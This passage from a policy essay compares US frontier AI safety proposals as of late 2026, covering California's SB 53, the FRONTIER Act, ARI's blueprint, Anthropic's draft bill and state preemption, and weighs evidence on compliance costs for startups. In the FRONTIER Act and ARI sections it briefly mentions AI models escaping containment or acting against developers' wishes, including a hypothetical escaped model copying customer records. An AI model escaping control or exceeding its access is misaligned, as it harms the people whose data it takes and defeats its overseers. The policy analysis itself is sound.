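- **Verification.** California has no routine way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has since partly answered this with its audit.
- **Updating.** California passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix an outdated definition. Congress may take years even when everyone agrees, so a federal agency would need power to change the thresholds and the required contents of frameworks. I find this the most persuasive objection to copying the law nationally.
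- **Emergencies.** A company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, except where its own framework promises to.

In June 2026, however, the federal government used an export control directive to block people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The government can evidently act in an emergency without a frontier AI law. But neither developers nor the public could have read in advance what would trigger such an order or how a company could get it lifted, which is why the group wants a defined procedure.

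### Why begin with disclosure?

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that nobody knows whether the number in the pathogen example should be 30, 100 or 1,000 hours, or whether hours of attack are the right measure. Ziosi and co-authors call this an evidence dilemma, because legislating early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets the state collect evidence in the meantime from the companies that have most of it. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

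Disclosure laws also make developers' voluntary promises enforceable. The California legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 requires large companies to publish a framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. This adds little work for careful developers. Such a law could also pass, whereas the governor vetoed California's more demanding SB 1047 in 2024. CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals have failed, while those that mirror industry practice have become law.

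I think this is a good argument for the first law but a weaker one for stopping there. It depends on regulators getting evidence, and California's narrow definition of an incident may exclude many of the near misses that would teach them most. California's first yearly summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and Illinois's until 2029. Aviation investigators learned from crashes that killed a handful of people, but a frontier AI regulator that hears mainly about deaths and catastrophes may learn very little before a disaster.

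The two camps partly agree, despite their slogans. The expert report that inspired SB 53 warned that transparency alone is insufficient, and Ziosi and co-authors write that the Act should not be the last word. They disagree with Americans for Responsible Innovation mostly about timing. The disagreement is sharper at the federal level because, if Congress adopted California's duties and barred the states from adding to them, those duties could remain the only ones for years.

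## What would a United States national floor contain?

The federal government already keeps some frontier models off the market, though no law defines when it may do so. In August 2026, the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law. One example is the June order that restricted Anthropic's Mythos model.

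Some executives would prefer written rules. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, gave OpenAI's reasons in July: officials were testing models before the administration had finished its framework for the tests, and an "undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent safety regime. Without a finished framework, a developer can't prepare for the tests or tell whether officials will treat its rivals the same way. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

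A written law would restrain officials as well as companies. But leaving officials some discretion lets them respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the statute. The main proposals differ in how much discretion they would leave. Their rules on catastrophic risk would cover only developers of the most advanced models.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members from both parties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

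| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Safety framework, registration, yearly outside audit, reports of catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
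| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

The startup in the earlier example, with $40 million in revenue and a model of 2 × 10^26 operations, would have to publish a report on the model and report incidents, much as in California. A company that earned $20 million a year and spent $1.5 billion over three years would count as large, although its revenue is far below California's $500 million threshold. But a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up. It wouldn't have to publish anything until it released a model, which leaves a gap for a well-funded laboratory that works in private.

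The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt. A model that escaped from a test environment and copied another company's customer records would probably count, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". In the announcement of the bill, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), one of the sponsors, Erin Houchin, mentioned a real escape that week.

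The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, more than a fifth of the annual revenue of a company that had just entered the top tier. That is a much stronger deterrent than California's fine of $1 million per violation.

The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them at least once a year. In the earlier pathogen example, this official could stop a developer from lowering its own test from 100 hours of expert attack to 30. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires only that the regulations address the topics it already lists. Depending on how cautious the official is, the regulations could set a real safety standard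 or require little more than a paragraph on each topic.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

Unlike the state frontier laws, the FRONTIER Act contains a general safety standard for the largest developers. The verification organisation must assess whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

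Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model seems to pass. If the developer could cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 by spending $1 million, the expected harm would fall by $9 billion, but the definition doesn't seem to require this because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The definition also lets benefits to customers make up for danger to people who never use the model. In practice, nobody could calculate the chance of disaster with any confidence, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

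### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them may make sense because, as 10^26 operations get cheaper, the bottom tier could begin to include startups whose models are no longer near the frontier.

But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and chips. These advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build dangerous models with less compute. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and could find that one was too high, but only Congress could lower it. ARI's blueprint would instead have the regulator adjust the compute threshold as it becomes a worse guide to capability, and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

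### Who would write the standard?

ARI wants the government to write minimum standards for every developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, or is training one, and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer's framework would have to cover five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
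- AI that automates AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns
- AI that acts against its developer's wishes or escapes control

For each risk, the developer would say how it tests, why the tests are good enough, which results require a response and when it would notify the government. It would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far it had automated its own research, because faster research could make the standards outdated before the next review.

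The regulator would update the standards periodically but could never let the level of protection fall. The blueprint allows it to relax a technical requirement if safety science improves, as long as the public is no less safe. In the pathogen example, it could replace the 100 hours of attack with a shorter and better test. But it would need to know that the new test protects people at least as well, and nobody knows how much safety 100 hours provides, so a cautious regulator would probably keep the old test and add the new one.

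ARI's law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would give Congress a chance to remove useless requirements, but if Congress failed to act, the whole floor would disappear, even though it is designed never to be lowered.

The blueprint would also let the regulator raise the standard for everyone after one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible. This would keep rivals from undercutting a careful developer by skipping the safeguard. But a developer may be slower to demonstrate a voluntary precaution if it expects the precaution to become compulsory.

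Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would also have government experts write the standards. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, write measurable standards and update them regularly, with specialised standards for open-source models. The release sets out principles and does not include bill text.

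Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a more general "duty of care", which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Such a duty would probably require the $1 million precaution in the example above, since leaving $9 billion of expected harm in place to save $1 million would hardly be reasonable. But it would give companies less certainty than a list of required tests, because they might not learn what was reasonable until an official or a judge disagreed with them.

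OpenAI's July proposal emphasizes testing more than a written safety standard. Lehane wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to help lead federal evaluation of the most advanced systems. Developers would also need independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protections. OpenAI has separately asked for mandatory rules for a few laboratories and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

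The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that requires a CAISI evaluation before release, because testing doesn't protect anybody if a bad result has no consequence. The evaluator can't block the model, and if it misses a deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The agency's staff and equipment also limit how well such a rule can work.

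### Who could stop a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

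Every order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so it should end much of the improvisation that companies complain about. But an administration could still cite another ground, such as export control, and the courts would have to decide whether it was evading the Act.

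An emergency order might also not cover a model with inadequate safeguards, because the model might not pose a "present or impending" catastrophe. The bill doesn't require permission before release. Under Cantwell's principles, a covered model should instead stay off the market until an independent audit confirms that it meets the federal standards. In Mingdong He's terms, this requirement is a ceiling, and it resembles drug approval more than car safety rules. It would catch unsafe models before the public could use them, but a shortage of auditors would delay safe ones.

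ARI's emergency orders would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. A petition would keep an order in force for a fixed period while the court decided whether there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The government could also recall a model already in use. ARI expects to need these powers rarely, because each developer's framework would have to state when the developer would stop. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer should halt until they had settled the question.

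Anthropic's June 2026 framework included authority to block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't also tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

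When a model is dangerous, it matters whether it can be taken off the market before a judge rules. Under the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, the model can be off the market while the judge considers the case. Under Anthropic's draft, it would presumably stay on the market unless the judge granted a temporary order. If the developer had published the weights, it might be useless if the government won later.

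Anthropic's approach would give a company more protection from officials who act for political reasons. Hashim suggests that Anthropic chose it for this reason, having been the target of a "capricious executive branch". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic got the balance wrong by worrying more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

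After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The following month, Amodei proposed five principles that go further than the draft. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test it. The other principles would give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, limit AI that improves AI, and moderate the pace of progress across the industry. The government could block both commercial releases and internal training. Stanton reports that Amodei's reason is that one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful, which is similar to the reasoning in the two-developer example.

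| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets a general test, the Under Secretary sets minimum framework rules | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| ARI blueprint | A federal regulator | Senior officials, with a court's approval needed after 72 hours |
| Anthropic's October draft | No agency | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
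| Amodei's November principles | Left open | The government, under a defined process |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | A general duty of care | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Cantwell's principles | NIST | A failed audit would prevent release |

### What would happen to state law?

The FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling on state law by stopping states from imposing new duties on AI developers about transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The bill's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, but because the bill refers to "new" duties, a court might ask whether existing ones survive. States could still enforce general law, protect children and regulate how people use AI.

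The sponsors want one national standard to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules, which Lehane argues would divert resources from safety work, especially at startups and small companies. This is plausible when a law applies to small companies. If a startup spent $15,000 on legal advice for each different state rule, 20 rules would cost it $300,000, an expense a large company could easily afford.

But the state frontier laws already exempt most startups, and the bill mostly preserves the state laws that are more likely to apply to them, such as those on chatbots for children or AI in hiring. Its preemption clause would therefore save most startups little or nothing today. Londono argues for a unifying federal statute because a patchwork of rules for other digital technologies proved costly and confusing. To spare most startups that patchwork, Congress would have to override many more state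 laws, including some that protect consumers and workers.

A better argument for preemption than its effect on small firms is that the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone, because developers offer the same models across the country. If California required experts to spend 200 hours attacking a model before release and Congress required 100, most developers would probably do 200. Texans would then live under a rule they had no vote on. Lehane also argues that states lack the classified information and technical staff to make national security decisions for the whole country.

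Opponents of preemption see the same process as a safeguard, because states can raise a standard that Congress sets too low and can act while Congress is still debating. In September, a coalition that included ARI wrote to the Senate asking for ARI's preferred approach, a strong federal floor that states are free to add to. The coalition urged the Senate not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Some conservatives also oppose preemption, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

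A weak federal law that blocks stronger state laws is especially dangerous when nobody can update it. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden the state frontier laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of the auditing research group AVERI, putting the critics' case, said that if Congress preempts many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

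The FRONTIER Act partly meets this condition. The Under Secretary could strengthen the requirements for frameworks every year, but couldn't lower the threshold of 10^26 training operations to cover more developers. If a model below the threshold could help somebody make a pathogen, a state might try to require a safety framework from its developer, but the developer could argue that the Act's preemption clause covers the whole subject of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. If the developer won, only Congress could impose a framework on it.

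Several compromises lie between full preemption and none:

- **Equivalence.** Under ARI's blueprint, a company that met the federal rule would automatically satisfy any state rule on the same conduct that was no stricter. It would still have to meet a stricter one. This would remove duplicate paperwork without lowering protection.
- **A condition.** Anthropic's June framework would have Congress override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that preemption should be "surgical" and leave the states free on matters such as child safety.
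- **A time limit.** An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The summary of the introduced bill mentions no such limit.

Equivalence seems the best of these for a supporter of a floor, but it wouldn't satisfy a company that wants a single rule, because a state could still set a stricter rule than the federal one. A time limit gives companies a single rule for a while and Congress a deadline. But three years is a long time in AI, and a weak rule might cause harm before it expired.

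### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November, when Stanton reported that AI legislation had largely stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

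*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce anything before the election. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The blueprint, the leaked draft and the two sets of principles are not bills before Congress.

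In the November midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority. Cantwell would normally be in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so an audit before release is more likely than it was in October.

President Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto whatever Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, saying that Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might now work with Democrats on safety.

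If they do, preemption is the obvious thing to trade. The administration has sought it, and many Democrats want enforceable safety standards that they can't pass alone. A deal that overrode the state laws might be the only way to get a strong federal floor before 2029, but the same bargaining could easily produce a weak one. Without a deal, developers will still face state laws that mostly require disclosure and a federal government that can intervene without telling them its criteria.

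## Do common rules push small firms out?

The same rule can burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose complying with an AI law costs every developer $2 million a year, because each needs much the same lawyers, testers and paperwork.

| Annual revenue | Share taken by a $2 million cost |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $40 million | 5% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% |

Many startups make no profit and run on investors' money. One that has $10 million in the bank and loses $8 million a year can last 15 months. The law would cut that to 12 months, so the startup might have to raise more money before its product was ready.

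In practice, compliance costs grow somewhat with size, since a large developer has more models to test. Revenue is also a poor yardstick for a firm that trains very large models. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that training a frontier model is expensive while asking it a question is cheap. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $56 million even at full speed. The startup in the earlier example had $40 million in revenue and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have spent more than $110 million on computing, so the $2 million in that example is less than 2% of its computing bill.

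Whether common rules push small firms out depends heavily on who counts as a developer. A fixed compliance cost could put a ten-person company out of business, but it is minor for any developer that can afford to train a frontier model.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on a rule that binds almost everybody comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It covers any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the firm is, and carries fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Its broad coverage makes it a good parallel for minimum rules that bind every AI developer, but a poor one for a law that covers only frontier developers.

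*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a million within a year. The researchers conclude that GDPR drove out over a third of the apps and that the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The researchers worry more about the new apps that were never released than about the apps that left the market, which had few users. The law seems to have deterred future successes as well as failures, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers could predict success, the higher costs would have deterred only the failures. Using a model, the researchers estimate that consumers lose 32% of the app market's value to them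 in the long run, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

The figure for departures is doubtful. Google was clearing outdated apps out of its store at the time, and the store lost more than 100,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, two months before the law took effect. That looks more like a mass removal by Google than thousands of developers leaving at once. Apple's store had no comparable drop.

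The fall in new apps is better supported, because their number dropped by about half on both companies' stores. But the drop began before the law took effect. Developers may have anticipated the law, as Janßen and colleagues think, or the drop may have had another cause. The researchers had very few unaffected apps for comparison, because the law applies to developers worldwide.

In the same study's survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built. These answers are direct evidence of harm, though on a smaller scale than the headline figures suggest. They probably understate the harm, because the survey missed developers who had quit the business.

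GDPR raised app makers' costs and also cut their income, because many of them depended on targeted advertising. Among developers who relied on ads, 38% reported lower revenue. An AI safety rule that required startups to test a model or report an incident wouldn't take away their source of income. The point about unpredictable success also applies to AI, since nobody knows which of today's startups will become important.

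### Investors and customers

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compares venture investment in EU technology firms with investment in those in the United States and the rest of the world, so that a worldwide slowdown in funding would cancel out. After the law took effect in 2018, EU firms got fewer deals and less money relative to the others. Firms that were new, worked with data or sold to consumers lost the most. The effect was much smaller between the law's passage in 2016 and its start.

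GDPR's negative effect on EU tech investment is better established than its size, which varies across press accounts. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, based on an early version of the study, while AdExchanger reports a 36% relative drop in investment, based on the published version.

Some of the money may also have moved rather than disappeared. If an investor puts $1 million into a Boston company instead of a Berlin one, the gap between the two regions grows by $2 million, although total investment hasn't changed. A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* by Jia, Jin and colleagues, partly supports this. American investors did fewer deals in the EU after the law and turned to companies closer to home. The data end in 2019, so they can't show whether investors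 came back once they understood the law.

The European evidence is a warning for any single state or country that binds every AI startup within its reach. It is much less relevant to a rule for frontier developers, because the firms that lost most in Europe were young, and such a rule would mostly not cover young firms.

Small firms can lose customers as well as investors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. Janßen and colleagues note that the drop in supplier use was temporary.

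A small supplier could lose business this way even if it complied fully and could easily afford to, because the website's owner felt safer with a famous name. A hospital choosing an AI system might well prefer a famous name for the same reason, particularly if it expected to share the blame when something went wrong. However, a public standard could also help a startup by giving it a way to show the hospital that it is no riskier than Google. The study can't show which effect would be larger for AI.

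### Small firms, large firms and the ones in between

Mingdong He writes, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, that evidence from the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, shows compliance costs "declining monotonically in firm size". This presumably means costs relative to a firm's size, since larger firms surely pay more in total. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, cite a study with a similar result, in which profits fell by 12% at small companies after the law but by less than 5% at large ones. They were writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups and opposes many state AI bills.

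American data show a different result. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. It combines ratings of how closely 19,636 job tasks relate to regulation with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.34% on a narrow definition of compliance and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax work.

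The share of wages spent on compliance was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, the mid-sized ones would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

Trebbi and colleagues give two reasons for this pattern. American law exempts small firms from many rules, so a firm takes on more duties as it grows. Beyond about 500 employees, it can give compliance work to full-time specialists and spread their salaries over a larger business. The researchers found no evidence that tougher enforcement against firms of certain sizes contributed.

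Both findings could be right, because He's claim concerns one law that binds nearly everyone, while Trebbi and colleagues measured a system full of exemptions. One would expect costs to fall steadily with firm size under a uniform rule, but to peak among mid-sized firms once legislators have protected the smallest ones.

But the American figures probably understate the burden on startups. They leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, as well as fees to outside lawyers. Those fees are a small part of compliance costs on average (8.7% in one survey of manufacturers), but a company with no lawyer of its own has to buy all its legal advice. The data also cover only existing firms, so they exclude founders who read the rules and gave up.

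The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois also spare the smallest firms. The burden of these laws, relative to company size, is therefore likely to be heaviest for a company that has just crossed the $500 million revenue line and competes with others twenty times its size.

### What would AI rules cost?

The best-known estimates concern the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and they differ widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation calculated that a firm with €10 million in turnover might pay up to €400,000 to comply and lose 40% of its profit.

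Most of the gap comes from the quality management system, a set of company-wide procedures for designing, testing and documenting products. Background research for the Commission estimated that building one from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and running it about €71,000 a year. The Center for Data Innovation counted all of this as a cost to the firm, and assumed that the firm earned a 10% profit. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the high figures applied only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. Many makers of medical devices, for example, have had such systems for years.

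The critics' number is a fair guess at what an unprepared small firm would pay in the first year, but it overstates the lasting burden. From the second year, the same firm would pay about €71,000 a year, or 7% of its profit. The Commission's number is too low for a startup selling its first product, which has no existing system to build on. Both estimates are based on the Act as first proposed, and neither covers developers of general-purpose models.

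Estimates for American bills need similar care. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a California committee's warning that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, might cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But the committee called the cost unknown, and the figure is for agencies that use AI, so it can't be used to estimate what a developer would pay.

As a rough estimate, suppose a developer needs ten specialists at $400,000 each and a $1 million yearly audit to meet frontier duties. The total of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with little more than $50 million in revenue could owe the same work, which would cost about 10% of its revenue. But that company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so compliance would add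 about 1.5% to its yearly spending.

Delay could easily cost more than salaries. If a developer had to hold back a finished model for two months because every qualified auditor was busy, it would pay for idle staff and computers while rivals took its customers. A large company with several models on the market could bear this better than a company with one.

### Why a company might ask for a rule

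The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that mainly benefits them. Companies can have a stronger motive to lobby than their customers do. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and brings five companies $20 million each. Each company would gladly spend a few million dollars to get the rule passed, but no customer would hire a lobbyist to save a dollar. Stigler thought one favour an industry would seek was control over the entry of new competitors.

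*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly which routes and approved no new trunk carrier (a major airline on the main routes) in 40 years.

A company can also benefit from a rule that costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this in 1983 as "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a large AI company has 10 million subscribers, a small rival has 100,000, and a new rule costs each company $2 million a year. That is 20 cents a year per subscriber for the large company and $20 for the small one. If the rival raises its price or closes, the large company may be able to charge each subscriber $1 more a year without losing any. It would then gain $8 million a year after compliance costs, and any increase above 20 cents would still leave it better off than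 before the rule.

Regulators can end up serving the industry without anyone planning it. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes lawmakers who face public anxiety about AI, lack expertise, and turn for advice to the firms they mean to regulate. Those firms will naturally describe what they already do as good practice.

### Are AI companies asking for rules they already meet?

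The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that common rules push small firms out. A well-funded frontier laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, including independent assessment and incident reporting. If the list became law, the article argues, a large company would meet it easily, while a smaller one would first have to set up a new team.

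The first half of the charge is mostly true, but it is weak evidence of motive. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for rules it already met, but so would a careful company that wanted to stop its rivals from undercutting it, like the developer in the earlier example who would rather test if the other one had to test too. One has to look at whom the rules would bind and who would write the details to tell the two motives apart.

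The evidence on which firms the rules would bind goes against the charge. OpenAI asks for duties on a handful of rich laboratories, not on startups. The other laboratories have costs much like its own, so the rule wouldn't give OpenAI the advantage in the subscriber example. If anything, the exempt startups would gain an advantage. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further, proposing that frontier statutes apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. The Next Web also notes that OpenAI's list would require it to report a kind of incident it had just been having, which suggests that its aim isn't only to hurt others.

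Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, are a more worrying exception. They can't monitor copies on other people's computers. If a law required every developer to monitor its models after release, a closed laboratory would hire more staff, but an open-weight developer couldn't comply at all. The large companies haven't openly asked for that result. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the biggest AI companies apart from Anthropic signed a letter in July supporting open-weight models. Signing a letter is easy, though, and the details of a monitoring rule would matter much more.

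The companies also disagree about what they want. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Google would have developers certify themselves to a new industry-funded, government-supervised body. Audits would at first mostly check whether a company followed its own process. OpenAI would strengthen an existing government testing centre, and Meta doesn't mention outside audits. This disagreement makes a single scheme to rig the rules less likely. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that an AI cartel will form, because Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of one and technology executives are used to fighting each other. But capture doesn't require a joint plan. Each company can push for the rules that suit it, and an industry-funded body would give them a convenient place to do so.

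### Cohere's objection

The Canadian developer Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while also asking for relief from competition law, an arrangement he calls a cartel.

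Gomez's best precedent is the credit-rating business. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission named three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. The commission later recognised a few more firms, but they disappeared in mergers, and by 2000 there were again only three. Companies paid these firms to rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis the firms gave top ratings to securities backed by bad mortgages.

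This is good evidence against letting officials choose approved firms by unpublished standards, but weaker evidence against a minimum that any developer can read and meet. Among the AI proposals, the closest equivalent to such selection by officials is the licensed verification organisation in the FRONTIER Act. The present federal practice of blocking releases on unstated criteria is also similar. The Next Web reports that the companies that have read the government's secret rules for reviewing frontier models are the incumbents. A published minimum would help a company in Cohere's position.

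The usual reply to smaller developers is that frontier duties don't apply to them. This is true of nearly all startups and probably of Cohere, since very few companies seem to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Perault and Ramaswamy's warning that New York's RAISE Act would burden startups was therefore overstated even in 2025, when the bill was aimed at companies that spent over $100 million on training.

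The reply is less reassuring for a company that hopes to catch up with the leaders. As computing gets cheaper, its next model may cross the threshold and become subject to duties that larger rivals helped design to fit their own procedures. Its customers might make similar demands even sooner. A bank that knows the largest developers pass a yearly safety audit could start asking every supplier for one, including those the law exempts.

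## How can rules go easier on startups without leaving gaps?

A legislature can exempt startups from a duty, or keep the duty and make it cheaper to meet. The American frontier AI laws mostly exempt them, using thresholds of compute, revenue or spending. The EU mostly makes compliance cheaper for small firms, through simpler paperwork, supervised trials and protection from some fines. An exemption saves a startup more money but leaves the public less protected if the startup's model turns out to be dangerous.

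### Estimating a model's training compute

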